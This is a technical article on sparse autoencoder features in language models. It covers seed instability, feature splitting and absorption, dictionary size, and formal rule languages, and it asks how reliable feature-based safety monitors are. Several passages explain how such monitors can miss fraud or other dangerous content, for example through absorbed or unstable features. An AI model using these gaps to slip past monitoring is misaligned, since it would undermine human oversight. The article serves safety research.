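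Dead features, which never become active, do not fully explain this collapse. They made up 69 per cent of the dictionary at k = 256, but only about 16 per cent of the active features were stable. Near-duplicate features were rare, and adjusting the matching threshold for each value of k did not close the gap.

A possible explanation comes from the uniqueness proofs, which require every group of 2k features to point in independent directions. Activations in Pythia 70M have 512 dimensions, so at k = 256 such a group would have to span the entire space. Allowing 256 active features in 512 dimensions hardly constrains the solution, so training with different seeds can produce different dictionaries.

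The share of unstable features also varies widely with the network and layer. Among the top-k SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, it ranged from 0.5 per cent in a late layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B to 47 per cent in a middle layer of Pythia 160M with a dictionary of 65,536 features. An engineer therefore has to measure the reappearance rate on the layer that the rule will use and can't rely on a rate from another model.

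All of these figures may overstate how well features would match if a separate team trained the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each used the same data in the same order for every run. Lim and colleagues say the shared order probably makes features easier to match, but they did not test runs with different orders.

### Limits on a subspace instead of a feature

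When a feature does not reappear after retraining, the new dictionary may have lost the feature's information or divided it among other features. If the information was divided, a rule can refer to the whole subspace that those features span, as it can for a concept that fills a plane. A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

An activation might have the value (2, 2, 2) in three dimensions of a much larger activation space. If one dictionary has features along the three axes, each feature has a value of 2. If a dictionary from another run has a feature along the diagonal (1, 1, 1), scaled to length one, that feature has a value of 6/√3, or about 3.46. A rule that keeps every feature below 3 therefore passes this activation with the first dictionary and raises an alarm with the second. The length of the activation within the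 three dimensions is √(2² + 2² + 2²), also about 3.46, and doesn't depend on the dictionary, so a limit on that length gives the same result with both.

Small errors in locating the subspace also have little effect on the limit. If the activation makes an angle of 10 degrees with the subspace that a new run finds, the measured length falls only from 3.46 to 3.41. But the rule becomes less specific. The activation (3.46, 0, 0) has the same length as (2, 2, 2), so the rule treats them alike even if only one of the two directions is dangerous.

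Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that unstable features share subspaces across runs. The main directions spanned by the unstable features in one dictionary accounted well for the unstable features in other dictionaries. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features by their direction worked nearly as well on another run.

To check whether shared subspaces can produce instability, the researchers built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 planted features. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 features almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces that different runs learned for them overlapped more than expected by chance.

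The simulation shows that crowding many features into a plane is enough to make them unstable, but it fits the idea of a shared subspace only imperfectly. If each run had placed 20 features at random angles in the plane, nearly every one would have had a match within the 46 degrees that a cosine of 0.7 allows. Only a quarter did, so many of the learned features must have pointed partly out of the plane or bunched together within it. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the simulation does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

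The size of the subspace is a bigger obstacle in practice. In GPT-2, where activations have 768 dimensions, the unstable features span about 450 to 500 effective dimensions, a count that gives less weight to directions the features barely use. An activation pointing in a random direction would have about 80 per cent of its length inside a 500-dimensional subspace, so almost any activation would trigger a rule that limits that length. Useful rules need much smaller subspaces, such as those Bhalla and colleagues looked for, but there is no reliable way to find them yet.

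### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to return to the older design, which uses ReLU and a penalty on feature strengths instead of a fixed k. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that these SAEs learned similar features from different seeds on GPT-2. When they trained SAEs only to preserve the model's output, the features differed greatly between seeds, so many different dictionaries can support the same behaviour. The features were similar again when the SAEs also had to reproduce the activations in later layers.

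Gerasimov and colleagues compared several SAE designs on the same layer of GPT-2. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and a hierarchical top-k SAE must work at several values of k at once.

| Design | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical top-k | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
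| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU design almost eliminates unstable features, but it leaves 16.7 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 10.8 per cent for top-k. A rule over its features would be easier to maintain but would cover less of what the network represents. The stability advantage may also depend on the setup. Paulo and Belrose agree that ReLU SAEs are more stable, but Song and colleagues found top-k SAEs more consistent. Differences in the number of dead features may explain part of the disagreement.

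As another remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many separately trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and explained almost as much variance. Its features were slightly easier to describe, but it did slightly worse on two tests of how cleanly an SAE separates concepts. The method requires extra training runs, though a modest number was enough.

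Selecting features by how often they reappear has another drawback for safety work, because it discards features that only one run found. If one of those is rare and dangerous, the pooled dictionary will be stable but missing that feature. An engineer could keep the discarded features on a separate list for inspection. The brief training at the end also moved some of the selected features to directions that reappear less often.

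Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrained how each feature's reading weights in the encoder relate to its direction in the decoder. They calculated an alignment score for each feature by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. In ordinary SAEs this score is close to 1 for many features and close to 0 for a substantial group. Features with low scores tend to be hard to interpret and missing from other runs. Aligned training forces every score to be exactly 1. For example, a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) could have reading weights such as (0.6, 0.8) or (1, 0.5), but not (0.8, −0.6), which would give a score of 0.

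Aligned training made features from different seeds more similar throughout training, nearly eliminated dead features and improved the reconstruction, with no extra settings to tune. It needs fewer resources than the other remedies, but Brzozowski and Chung tested it on only two fairly small models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it was also slightly worse at isolating an unwanted concept when few features were active. They report the average similarity between nearest neighbours, so we don't know how likely it is that a 20-feature rule could be restored after aligned training.

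Archetypal SAEs seemed to offer a more direct solution. They restrict each feature to a weighted average of typical activations, which a clustering algorithm selects beforehand, and their designers reported more stable dictionaries. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung attribute the added stability to how training starts. Every run begins with the same typical activations as its features, so the dictionaries are identical before training and mostly stay that way.

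They repeated the experiment on Pythia 160M with random starting points, measuring the distance between two features as one minus their cosine similarity. The average distance from a feature to its nearest neighbour in the other archetypal SAE fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary top-k SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal restriction slowed convergence. They then gave ordinary top-k SAEs the same shared starting point as archetypal ones. The ordinary SAEs had a smaller average distance between paired features (0.112, compared with 0.170 for archetypal SAEs) and explained more of the variance (91 per cent, compared with 76). The comparison covers one layer of one language model and a small set of images, with no search for better settings.

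Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs that started far apart come to agree. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the features. But stability may be enough for an engineer who only wants to keep a rule working, and the engineer can get it easily by starting the new training from the old dictionary. This wouldn't help another team that trains a dictionary from scratch.

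Comparisons between published dictionaries can also be misleading if the dictionaries started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection did, so close matches between them may be partly due to the shared seed.

### Can a rule simply freeze one dictionary?

An engineer could avoid retraining the dictionary by storing one SAE, both encoder and decoder, and writing every rule over its features. As long as the network also stays the same, each check will keep giving the same result for a given input, even if other seeds would have produced different features.

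Retraining the dictionary also doesn't invalidate the evidence behind a rule. The scam email experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, measured the network's response to a particular direction, and its result would hold even if no other SAE found that direction. Freezing the dictionary therefore resolves most of the concern about seeds for a monitor attached to one deployed model.

Freezing a dictionary makes its omissions permanent, and in the nine runs on Pythia 160M, every dictionary was missing many features that others contained. The engineer could freeze several dictionaries and write rules over all of them. But features in a top-k SAE compete to be active, so the engineer would have to store and run each SAE whole instead of copying out the few features of interest.

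Freezing a dictionary also doesn't settle whose dictionary to use. Suppose a company and a regulator each train an SAE on the same model and freeze it. If the company's dictionary has the three axis features and the regulator's has the diagonal one, the same limit of 3 raises an alarm only for the regulator. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. The two parties could agree to use one dictionary, but that would not make its features the right ones to regulate.

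Developers also eventually change the network. Duan found that after fine-tuning, a map between the old and new activations often repairs a stored direction, although Shire and Kim showed that the threshold may need separate correction. Rules are harder to carry over to a network trained again from a new seed. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests on nine separately trained copies of Pythia 70M and calls the direct transfer of an SAE between them "catastrophic". According to the post, the features agree only after an unknown rotation of the activation space, like the quarter turn that moved (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). An engineer could estimate the rotation from shared texts, much as Duan fitted maps between versions of a model. The estimated rotation then becomes part of the rule, and the engineer has to check every limit again on the new network.

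## Comparisons of small and large dictionaries

Before freezing a dictionary, an engineer has to choose its size, and dictionaries of different sizes divide the same activations differently. In one early example, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as plain text. A larger dictionary replaced it with three narrower features, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64. Researchers call this feature splitting. An engineer could rewrite a limit on the base64 feature as limits on all three, but only after noticing that the three belong together.

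Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a dictionary of any size contains canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique (has no alternative versions), complete (leaves nothing out) and atomic (no feature divides into smaller parts). If canonical units existed, a company and a regulator could write rules over the same list without arguing about whose dictionary to use.

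### Stitching features into a smaller dictionary

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 to 98,304. They also used two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features. To compare sizes, they invented stitching, which adds features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error.

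Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the small dictionary has only the direction (1, 0). It rebuilds the activation as (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. Adding 4 units of (0, 1) from the larger dictionary brings the error to zero, so that feature carries new information. Adding 3 more units of (1, 0) from the larger dictionary instead gives (6, 0) and raises the error to 25, because the small dictionary already had that information. Leask and colleagues call the first kind of feature novel and the second a reconstruction feature. A reconstruction feature has to replace its counterparts in the small dictionary instead of being added to them.

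Testing every combination of features would take too much computing, so the researchers sorted features by direction. On GPT-2, they counted a feature as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. On Gemma, a threshold of 0.4 predicted the change in error better.

Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. Adding these novel features to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3, so a rule written over that dictionary could not refer to "make sure". On texts where this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.589 higher than on other texts, compared with 0.293 higher for the larger dictionary.

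The largest dictionary also appeared incomplete. The error fell from 2.72 at 768 features to 1.21 at 49,152 and 1.14 at 98,304, so the last doubling still reduced it.

### Nine features in place of six

Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and would need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, and would need only one of them.

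The training loss is lower with the nine combined features. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the penalty for using both is 2λ. A single "blue square" direction of length one needs a strength of √2 to give the same reconstruction, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. The larger dictionary contains no new information about colour or shape, and it no longer has a feature for blue.

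Matching directions to carry rules between dictionaries can put a rule on the wrong feature. The cosine between "blue" and "blue square" is 1/√2, or 0.707, which just passes the usual threshold of 0.7. A limit on "blue" could therefore end up on "blue square" and miss every blue circle and blue triangle. Without feature names, an engineer would have to compare the stored inputs that activate each feature to catch this mistake.

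To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions from one GPT-2 dictionary and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 features. On average, it described each direction with four of these features. It divided the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that respond to scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the direction for "Android operating system" included mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

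To check these divisions, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. When the researchers replaced each part's direction with its nearest counterpart from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

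Leask and colleagues conclude from these experiments that SAEs do not find canonical units, because smaller dictionaries are incomplete, many features in larger ones are not atomic, and each dictionary size gives a different set of features. The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may well have a component that none of its parts supplies. A direction that can be written as a sum might also work as a single unit in the network's later computation, which the experiments did not test. The researchers studied two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

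### How a broad feature loses cases

Another problem can arise when a dictionary has both an "Einstein" feature and a general feature for words that start with E. If the "Einstein" feature already supplies the information that the word starts with E, the general feature can stay inactive on "Einstein". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use the term "feature absorption" for cases where a broad feature fails to activate because a narrower feature already covers them.

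The main example comes from an SAE with about 16,000 features on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 is active on most words that start with S, but on "short" it is inactive and feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for words that start with S, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But it is about five times as strong on "short" as feature 6510 is on other S words, so it supplies a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing feature 1085 made the model much less confident about the word's first letter. Removing only the part of feature 1085 that lies outside the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

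Absorption occurs because it lowers the training loss. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", with length one and at right angles. The word "sun" has the activation s, and "short" has the activation s + t. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with an adjustable degree of absorption δ, from 0 to 1. The broad feature reads the activation with the weights s − δt, and the narrow feature has the direction t + δs. On "short", the broad feature then has a strength of 1 − δ and the narrow one a strength of 1, which gives the reconstruction

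(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

The reconstruction is perfect for both "short" and "sun" at every δ. But the total strength on "short" is 2 − δ, so it falls from 2 to 1 as absorption becomes complete. This proof uses a penalty that ignores the lengths of the directions, but a penalty that includes them, like the one used for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, still falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours full absorption whenever a narrow feature occurs only together with a broad one.

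To confirm this, Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with a second, broader one, the SAE's version of the broader feature kept the correct direction but stopped activating when both were present.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

First letters make a good test because anyone can check the right answer. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter. They trained a probe for each letter on the model's activations, and found the SAE feature or small group of features that best tracked that letter. They then collected words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of those features.

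A missed word counted as absorption only if some other feature had clearly the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. The researchers think this rate underestimates the problem, since it leaves out cases in which several features together replace the broad feature or the broad feature is only weakened. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of the model's 26, because after that the model has moved the spelling information to another position in the text.

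Every language-model SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones with 16,000 or 65,000 features. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Features in very sparse dictionaries missed many words with the right letter, while features in dense ones were often active on words with the wrong letter. No SAE feature did as well as the probes. Absorption also appeared in SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including top-k SAEs, which don't penalize activation strength.

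One possible remedy is to train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, as Matryoshka SAEs do. According to *HiPACE* (2026), these SAEs score better on a standard set of SAE tests when the number of active features is moderate. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) notes that ordinary SAEs generally recover features in artificial data under favourable conditions, but that absorption and splitting appear when the features form hierarchies.

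### A limit that raises no alarm

Suppose an engineer writes a rule that limits a broad fraud feature, and the dictionary also has a narrow feature for fake invoices. If the narrow feature has absorbed those cases, the rule will not trigger on fake invoices. It will still work on other scams, so a test with a few typical scam emails could easily miss the gap. Chanin and colleagues list tracking bias and deceptive behaviour as uses where absorption is a particular concern.

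Absorption can also be partial, which makes a numerical limit unreliable. In one of their artificial examples, the true strength of the broad feature varied slightly around 1:

| True strength of broad feature | Is the narrow feature present? | Strength the SAE gives the broad feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | Yes | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 0.00 |

A limit of 0.5 would raise an alarm only in the top row. Even when the narrow feature occurred without the broad one 5 per cent of the time, the broad feature's strength in the SAE was only 0.67 with both present.

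Absorption is a greater danger for unnamed features. Chanin and colleagues could find the gap at "short" because they knew which words start with S. Nobody can list the inputs that should activate an unnamed feature, so its gaps look like ordinary behaviour.

An engineer could get around this by measuring the activation's component along the feature's direction, without using the encoder. The activation s + t has a component of 1 along s even when the SAE gives the broad feature a strength of zero. Inputs with a large component but no feature activity are therefore candidates for absorption, and the engineer can find them without a label. But real directions are not all at right angles. An unrelated feature with a strength of 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with s would also add 1 to the measurement, so the engineer would have to inspect many false alarms.

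### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues offer a more hopeful account of what happens as dictionaries grow. Their uniqueness theorem assumed that a model's activations are built from a fixed set of atomic features. Under the same assumption, they prove a recovery principle for dictionaries too small to hold the whole set. With suitable sparsity, such a dictionary approximately contains the atomic features most common in its training data. A larger dictionary keeps them and adds rarer ones.

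They give the example of choosing a small vocabulary to describe the view from a window, which usually includes a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for "tree beside a sidewalk" would save space, but describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus another meaning "without the sidewalk". With separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", the vocabulary still has two words, but a tree on its own takes only one.

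The theorem guarantees that a dictionary of size m contains an atomic feature if

p ≥ C × T(m)

Here p is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, and T(m) is the sum of these shares over all atomic features outside the m most common. C is a constant that does not depend on the dictionary's size. The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number of features grows only with the square root of m, so doubling that number requires a dictionary four times as large. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

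The proof also requires the SAE to use exactly the right number of active features, and any two atomic features to occur apart often enough. A companion theorem allows one feature to occur only with another, such as "dog" with "pet". It guarantees that the SAE's learned features are active on the right inputs, but their directions may differ from those of the atomic features.

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions. Many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. Sufficiently large dictionaries should contain both broad features and narrower versions of them.

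They tested these on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, typically so that a search engine can compare texts. They trained top-k SAEs on about 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the dictionary size from 512 to 131,072 and raising k in steps from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

### Features that persist as dictionaries grow

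For the first prediction, a feature counted as persistent if every larger dictionary had a match for it with a cosine of at least 0.7. The table also gives the share of Gemini features that had a match in another dictionary of the same size with a different seed.

| Size | Larger dictionaries | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched across seeds, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
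| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary persisted through five larger dictionaries, which suggests that larger dictionaries do not simply replace broad features with narrow ones. The share was much lower for the 32,768-feature dictionary, even though each feature had to match in only two larger dictionaries. Dictionary size may not be the main reason features were lost, because almost as many were lost when only the random seed changed. The number of persistent Gemini features still rose, from 2,974 at size 4,096 to 15,881 at 32,768.

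Common features were more likely to persist. In dictionaries of 16,384 features or more, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 per cent of the time. This supports the recovery principle, but it is a problem for rules about rare dangers.

To test the second prediction, the researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five mixtures of texts, such as one with Wikipedia material and one without. Between 26 and 59 per cent of features matched across pairs of mixtures. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15 per cent of its directions matched, and typically 1 per cent. One mixture contained all the others, so the higher figures partly reflect shared texts.

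A feature can also respond to different things in new kinds of text without retraining. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, applied a GPT-2 SAE trained on web pages to computer code. One feature that responded to islands and beaches on the web pages was active within nested indentation in the code. An engineer should therefore check a rule on the kind of text the deployed model will process, whatever the size of the dictionary.

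### Broad features that return

The third prediction is the most relevant to absorption. Peng and colleagues grouped words by their first one or two letters, cities by country and continent, and species by biological classification. At every level of these hierarchies, the best single feature tracked its category most accurately, on average, in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features.

Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and came back later. For words starting with "a", the researchers chose the best feature in each Gemini dictionary and measured how many words it was active on in four smaller groups:

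| Dictionary size | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96.2% | 87.7% | 99.3% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 23.6% | 33.9% | 38.8% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 98.0% |

The four groups contained 1,157 test words. The "a" feature missed about 4 per cent of them in the smallest and largest dictionaries, but 63 per cent in the dictionary of 2,048. A limit on this feature would therefore have worked well in the smallest and largest dictionaries but badly in the one of 2,048.

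Peng and colleagues explain the pattern using pets as an example. If an SAE can use only one feature for cats and dogs, it learns a general pet feature. With two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", and no feature is active on both animals. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. Setting k, the number of active features allowed, too low has the same effect as making the dictionary too small, because representing a cat as "pet" plus "cat" uses two active features, while "pet and cat" uses one. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active features.

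The dip also shows a weakness in testing persistence by direction. At size 2,048, the best "a" feature pointed almost entirely along the "a" direction of the largest dictionary but missed most of the words. When Peng and colleagues compared features by activity instead of direction, the persistent share at size 4,096 fell from 72.6 to 59.7 per cent for Gemini and from 69.4 to 66.4 per cent for Nemotron. The lower figures are the better guide for writing rules.

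### How far the two accounts conflict

Leask and colleagues and Peng and colleagues agree that small dictionaries are incomplete. Much of their apparent disagreement comes from asking about different features. Leask and colleagues asked which features of the larger dictionary were new or combined, while Peng and colleagues asked which features of the smaller one survived in the larger. Most of a small dictionary can survive in a larger one that also contains many new and combined features.

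The studies also differed in sparsity. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues averaged between 35 and 44 active features at every size, while Peng and colleagues quadrupled k over their range. According to the pet example, keeping the number of active features low in a large dictionary should produce combined features. The same explanation fits the high absorption rates in wide, sparse dictionaries. It may also fit the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in a top-k SAE trained on artificial data, which had k = 2 when an average of 2.14 features were present.

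For SAEs with a penalty on feature strengths, Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a feature that is active only when another is, unless both have the same direction. A "labrador" feature and a complete "dog" feature therefore cannot coexist, whatever the dictionary's size. Splitting can also continue until a wide enough dictionary has a separate feature for every direction in which the data lie, because a single feature aimed straight at an input has a lower penalty than two features that describe it together.

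This does not contradict the recovery principle, because the theorems cover different dictionaries. Peng and colleagues fix the number of active features at k and do not penalise their strength, so a broad and a narrow feature can both be active without penalty if k is large enough. Their theorem also covers only dictionaries with fewer features than the model has atomic features, and it assumes that no small group of features is redundant. The nine colour-and-shape features break that assumption, because "blue square" plus "red circle" gives the same activation as "blue circle" plus "red square". The theorem's assumptions therefore exclude the kind of dictionary that worries Leask and colleagues, but a real SAE could still learn one.

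Measurements of hierarchies are also hard to compare. Dorrell found no pair of features that broke his condition among about 3,700 in a GPT-2 SAE, tested on its own training data. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow features in their largest Gemini dictionary, including "Food" and "Potatoes", but they required the broad feature to be active in at least about 70 per cent of the narrow feature's cases, not all of them. A broad feature that was inactive in up to 30 per cent of those cases could pass that test and still be a poor basis for a safety rule.

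The largest open question is whether the results on embedding models hold for models that generate text. Peng and colleagues call testing this a natural next step. Until somebody repeats their tests on the internal layers of a chat model, increasing k along with dictionary size, the evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma is more relevant to safety rules than theirs.

### Choosing a size for a rule

Leask and colleagues advise people to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task. They tested how accurately the best single feature in each dictionary detected a category, and the most accurate size varied by category. An engineer writing a rule about fraud can follow the advice by collecting examples of fraud and comparing dictionaries on them. The advice is little help with an unnamed feature, because there are no labelled examples of it.

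The recovery principle suggests using large dictionaries with a high k. It also suggests that an engineer choosing among unnamed features could prefer those that have a match in every larger dictionary, in both activity and direction. A rule over such a feature is less likely to depend on a combination that appears at only one dictionary size. But a rare dangerous feature may appear only in the largest dictionary, and then there is no larger one to check it against.

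Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a way to choose the size without labels. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to somebody else, and prefer the dictionary that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy. With L active features out of D, and B bits for each strength, the cost per token is at most about

L × (B + log₂ D)

The term log₂ D is the number of bits needed to identify an active feature, so it grows with the size of the dictionary. A GPT-2 SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength uses about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the raw activation at the same precision.

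This measure can also show when a combined feature is worthwhile. Suppose A and B are each present in 10 per cent of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together in 1 per cent. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare two features, for A and B, with three that never overlap, for A alone, B alone and both. The three are always sparser, and here they reduce the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19. But recording which features are active takes about 0.95 bits with three and 0.94 with two, so the shorter code keeps A and B separate. If A and B occur together in 8 per cent of inputs, the three features need only 0.69 bits, so the combined feature is worthwhile.

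Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. Very wide dictionaries learned whole digits, narrow ones learned small fragments, and the dictionary with the shortest code learned pen strokes that several digits share. They have not tested the method on safety rules. Minimizing code length gives little weight to rare inputs, so the selected dictionary could merge or omit a dangerous feature that seldom occurs.

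An engineer with dictionaries of several sizes could write the rule over a broad feature in a small one, find the features in larger ones that are active on the same stored inputs, and raise an alarm when any of these features exceeds its limit. This would cover some of the cases that the broad feature misses because of absorption. Inputs on which the dictionaries disagree would show where the rule may have gaps, even if nobody can say what the features represent.

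## Formal rules over features, and experiments that choose features by their effect

A rule that covers related features in several dictionaries must be stated exactly, or two engineers will check it differently. Computer scientists have designed formal languages for rules about what a network represents internally, mainly for networks that classify images. These languages refer to concepts by name, but the software that checks the rules doesn't use the names' meanings.

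### Languages for rules about concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a language called Con-spec. Its basic statement compares two concepts in one image, so "wheels > ears" means that wheels are more strongly present than ears. Another statement gives the classifier's answer. Engineers combine these with "and", "or" and "not" to write rules such as

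predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

Under this rule, whenever the classifier answers "truck", wheels must be more strongly present than ears.

To give the rules an exact meaning, Mangal and colleagues use a map called rep, which assigns a function to every concept name. The function takes an image and returns the concept's strength. The statement "wheels > ears" is true of an image v exactly when

rep(wheels)(v) > rep(ears)(v)

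A classifier satisfies a rule if the rule holds for every image in a chosen scope, which may be all possible images, a region of them, or a finite test set.

The definitions allow any function that returns a strength, and Mangal and colleagues note that it could be a neural network. A sparse autoencoder's encoder would also fit the definitions. As with the limit on the biological weapons feature, the name makes no difference to the check, which uses the function to determine when a predicate applies. An engineer could write "feature 17" instead of "wheels" and get the same results, but using another concept's function for "wheels" could change them.

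The way Mangal and colleagues built the function does require a name for the concept. They used CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one shared space. For each concept, they averaged the representations of several captions that mention it, and measured how closely an image's representation pointed in the resulting direction. They also fitted a map from the classifier's activations to CLIP's. Nobody can write captions that mention an unnamed feature, or check that its strengths agree with human judgement, as Mangal and colleagues did for their concepts.

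Comparing two strengths can also be safer than setting a numerical limit. If an update multiplies both strengths by 1.2, values of 3 and 2 become 3.6 and 2.4. The first is still larger than the second, but it now exceeds a limit of 3.5 and raises an alarm. The comparison helps only if the update affects both features in the same way.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, started from a rule that nobody can write in terms of pixels: a self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign appears. They let a second network, g, stand in for the definition of a stop sign. If f is the network that controls the car, the rule becomes

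if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Software then combines both networks and the negation of the rule into one formula and searches for an input that makes the formula true, which would be a counterexample to the rule. If none exists, the rule holds for every input, including untested ones.

Xie and colleagues suggest that engineers could train networks like g themselves, take them from public collections or get them from regulators. A regulator could also publish a detector for an unnamed feature. However, the proof covers only what g detects. If g misses stop signs covered in snow, the car can drive past them without breaking the rule. People can find that mistake by testing g on photographs of snowy signs. They can't test a detector for an unnamed feature this way because they don't know what to photograph.

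More recent work takes the concepts from the network under test. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, attach small linear classifiers to its hidden layers and train them on labelled examples of concepts such as "red" and "octagonal". They then look for the smallest change to an image that breaks a rule such as

red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign

Letting statements be partly true guides the search. Suppose the network scores an image 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.3 for stop sign. If multiplication stands for "and", the image is red, octagonal and not a stop sign to a degree of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The rule that red, octagonal images are stop signs is therefore true to a degree of 1 − 0.50, or about 0.50, and the search alters the pixels to push that degree towards zero.

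Engineers can add the altered images to the training data to make the network more robust. In tests on image and code models, Dankworth and colleagues found that this worked about as well as training on ordinary adversarial examples and was better at removing the network's reliance on misleading cues. A year earlier, in *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) had only hypothesised such benefits. They preferred labelled examples to CLIP partly because captions may not separate similar concepts, such as a circle and an octagon. Labelled examples remove the need for a caption, but the person labelling them must still be able to recognise the concept.

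### One rule written out in full

The rule "in context C, feature i stays below t" can take the following form:

for every input x in B and every position p in x: if C(x, p), then f_i(a_p(x)) < t

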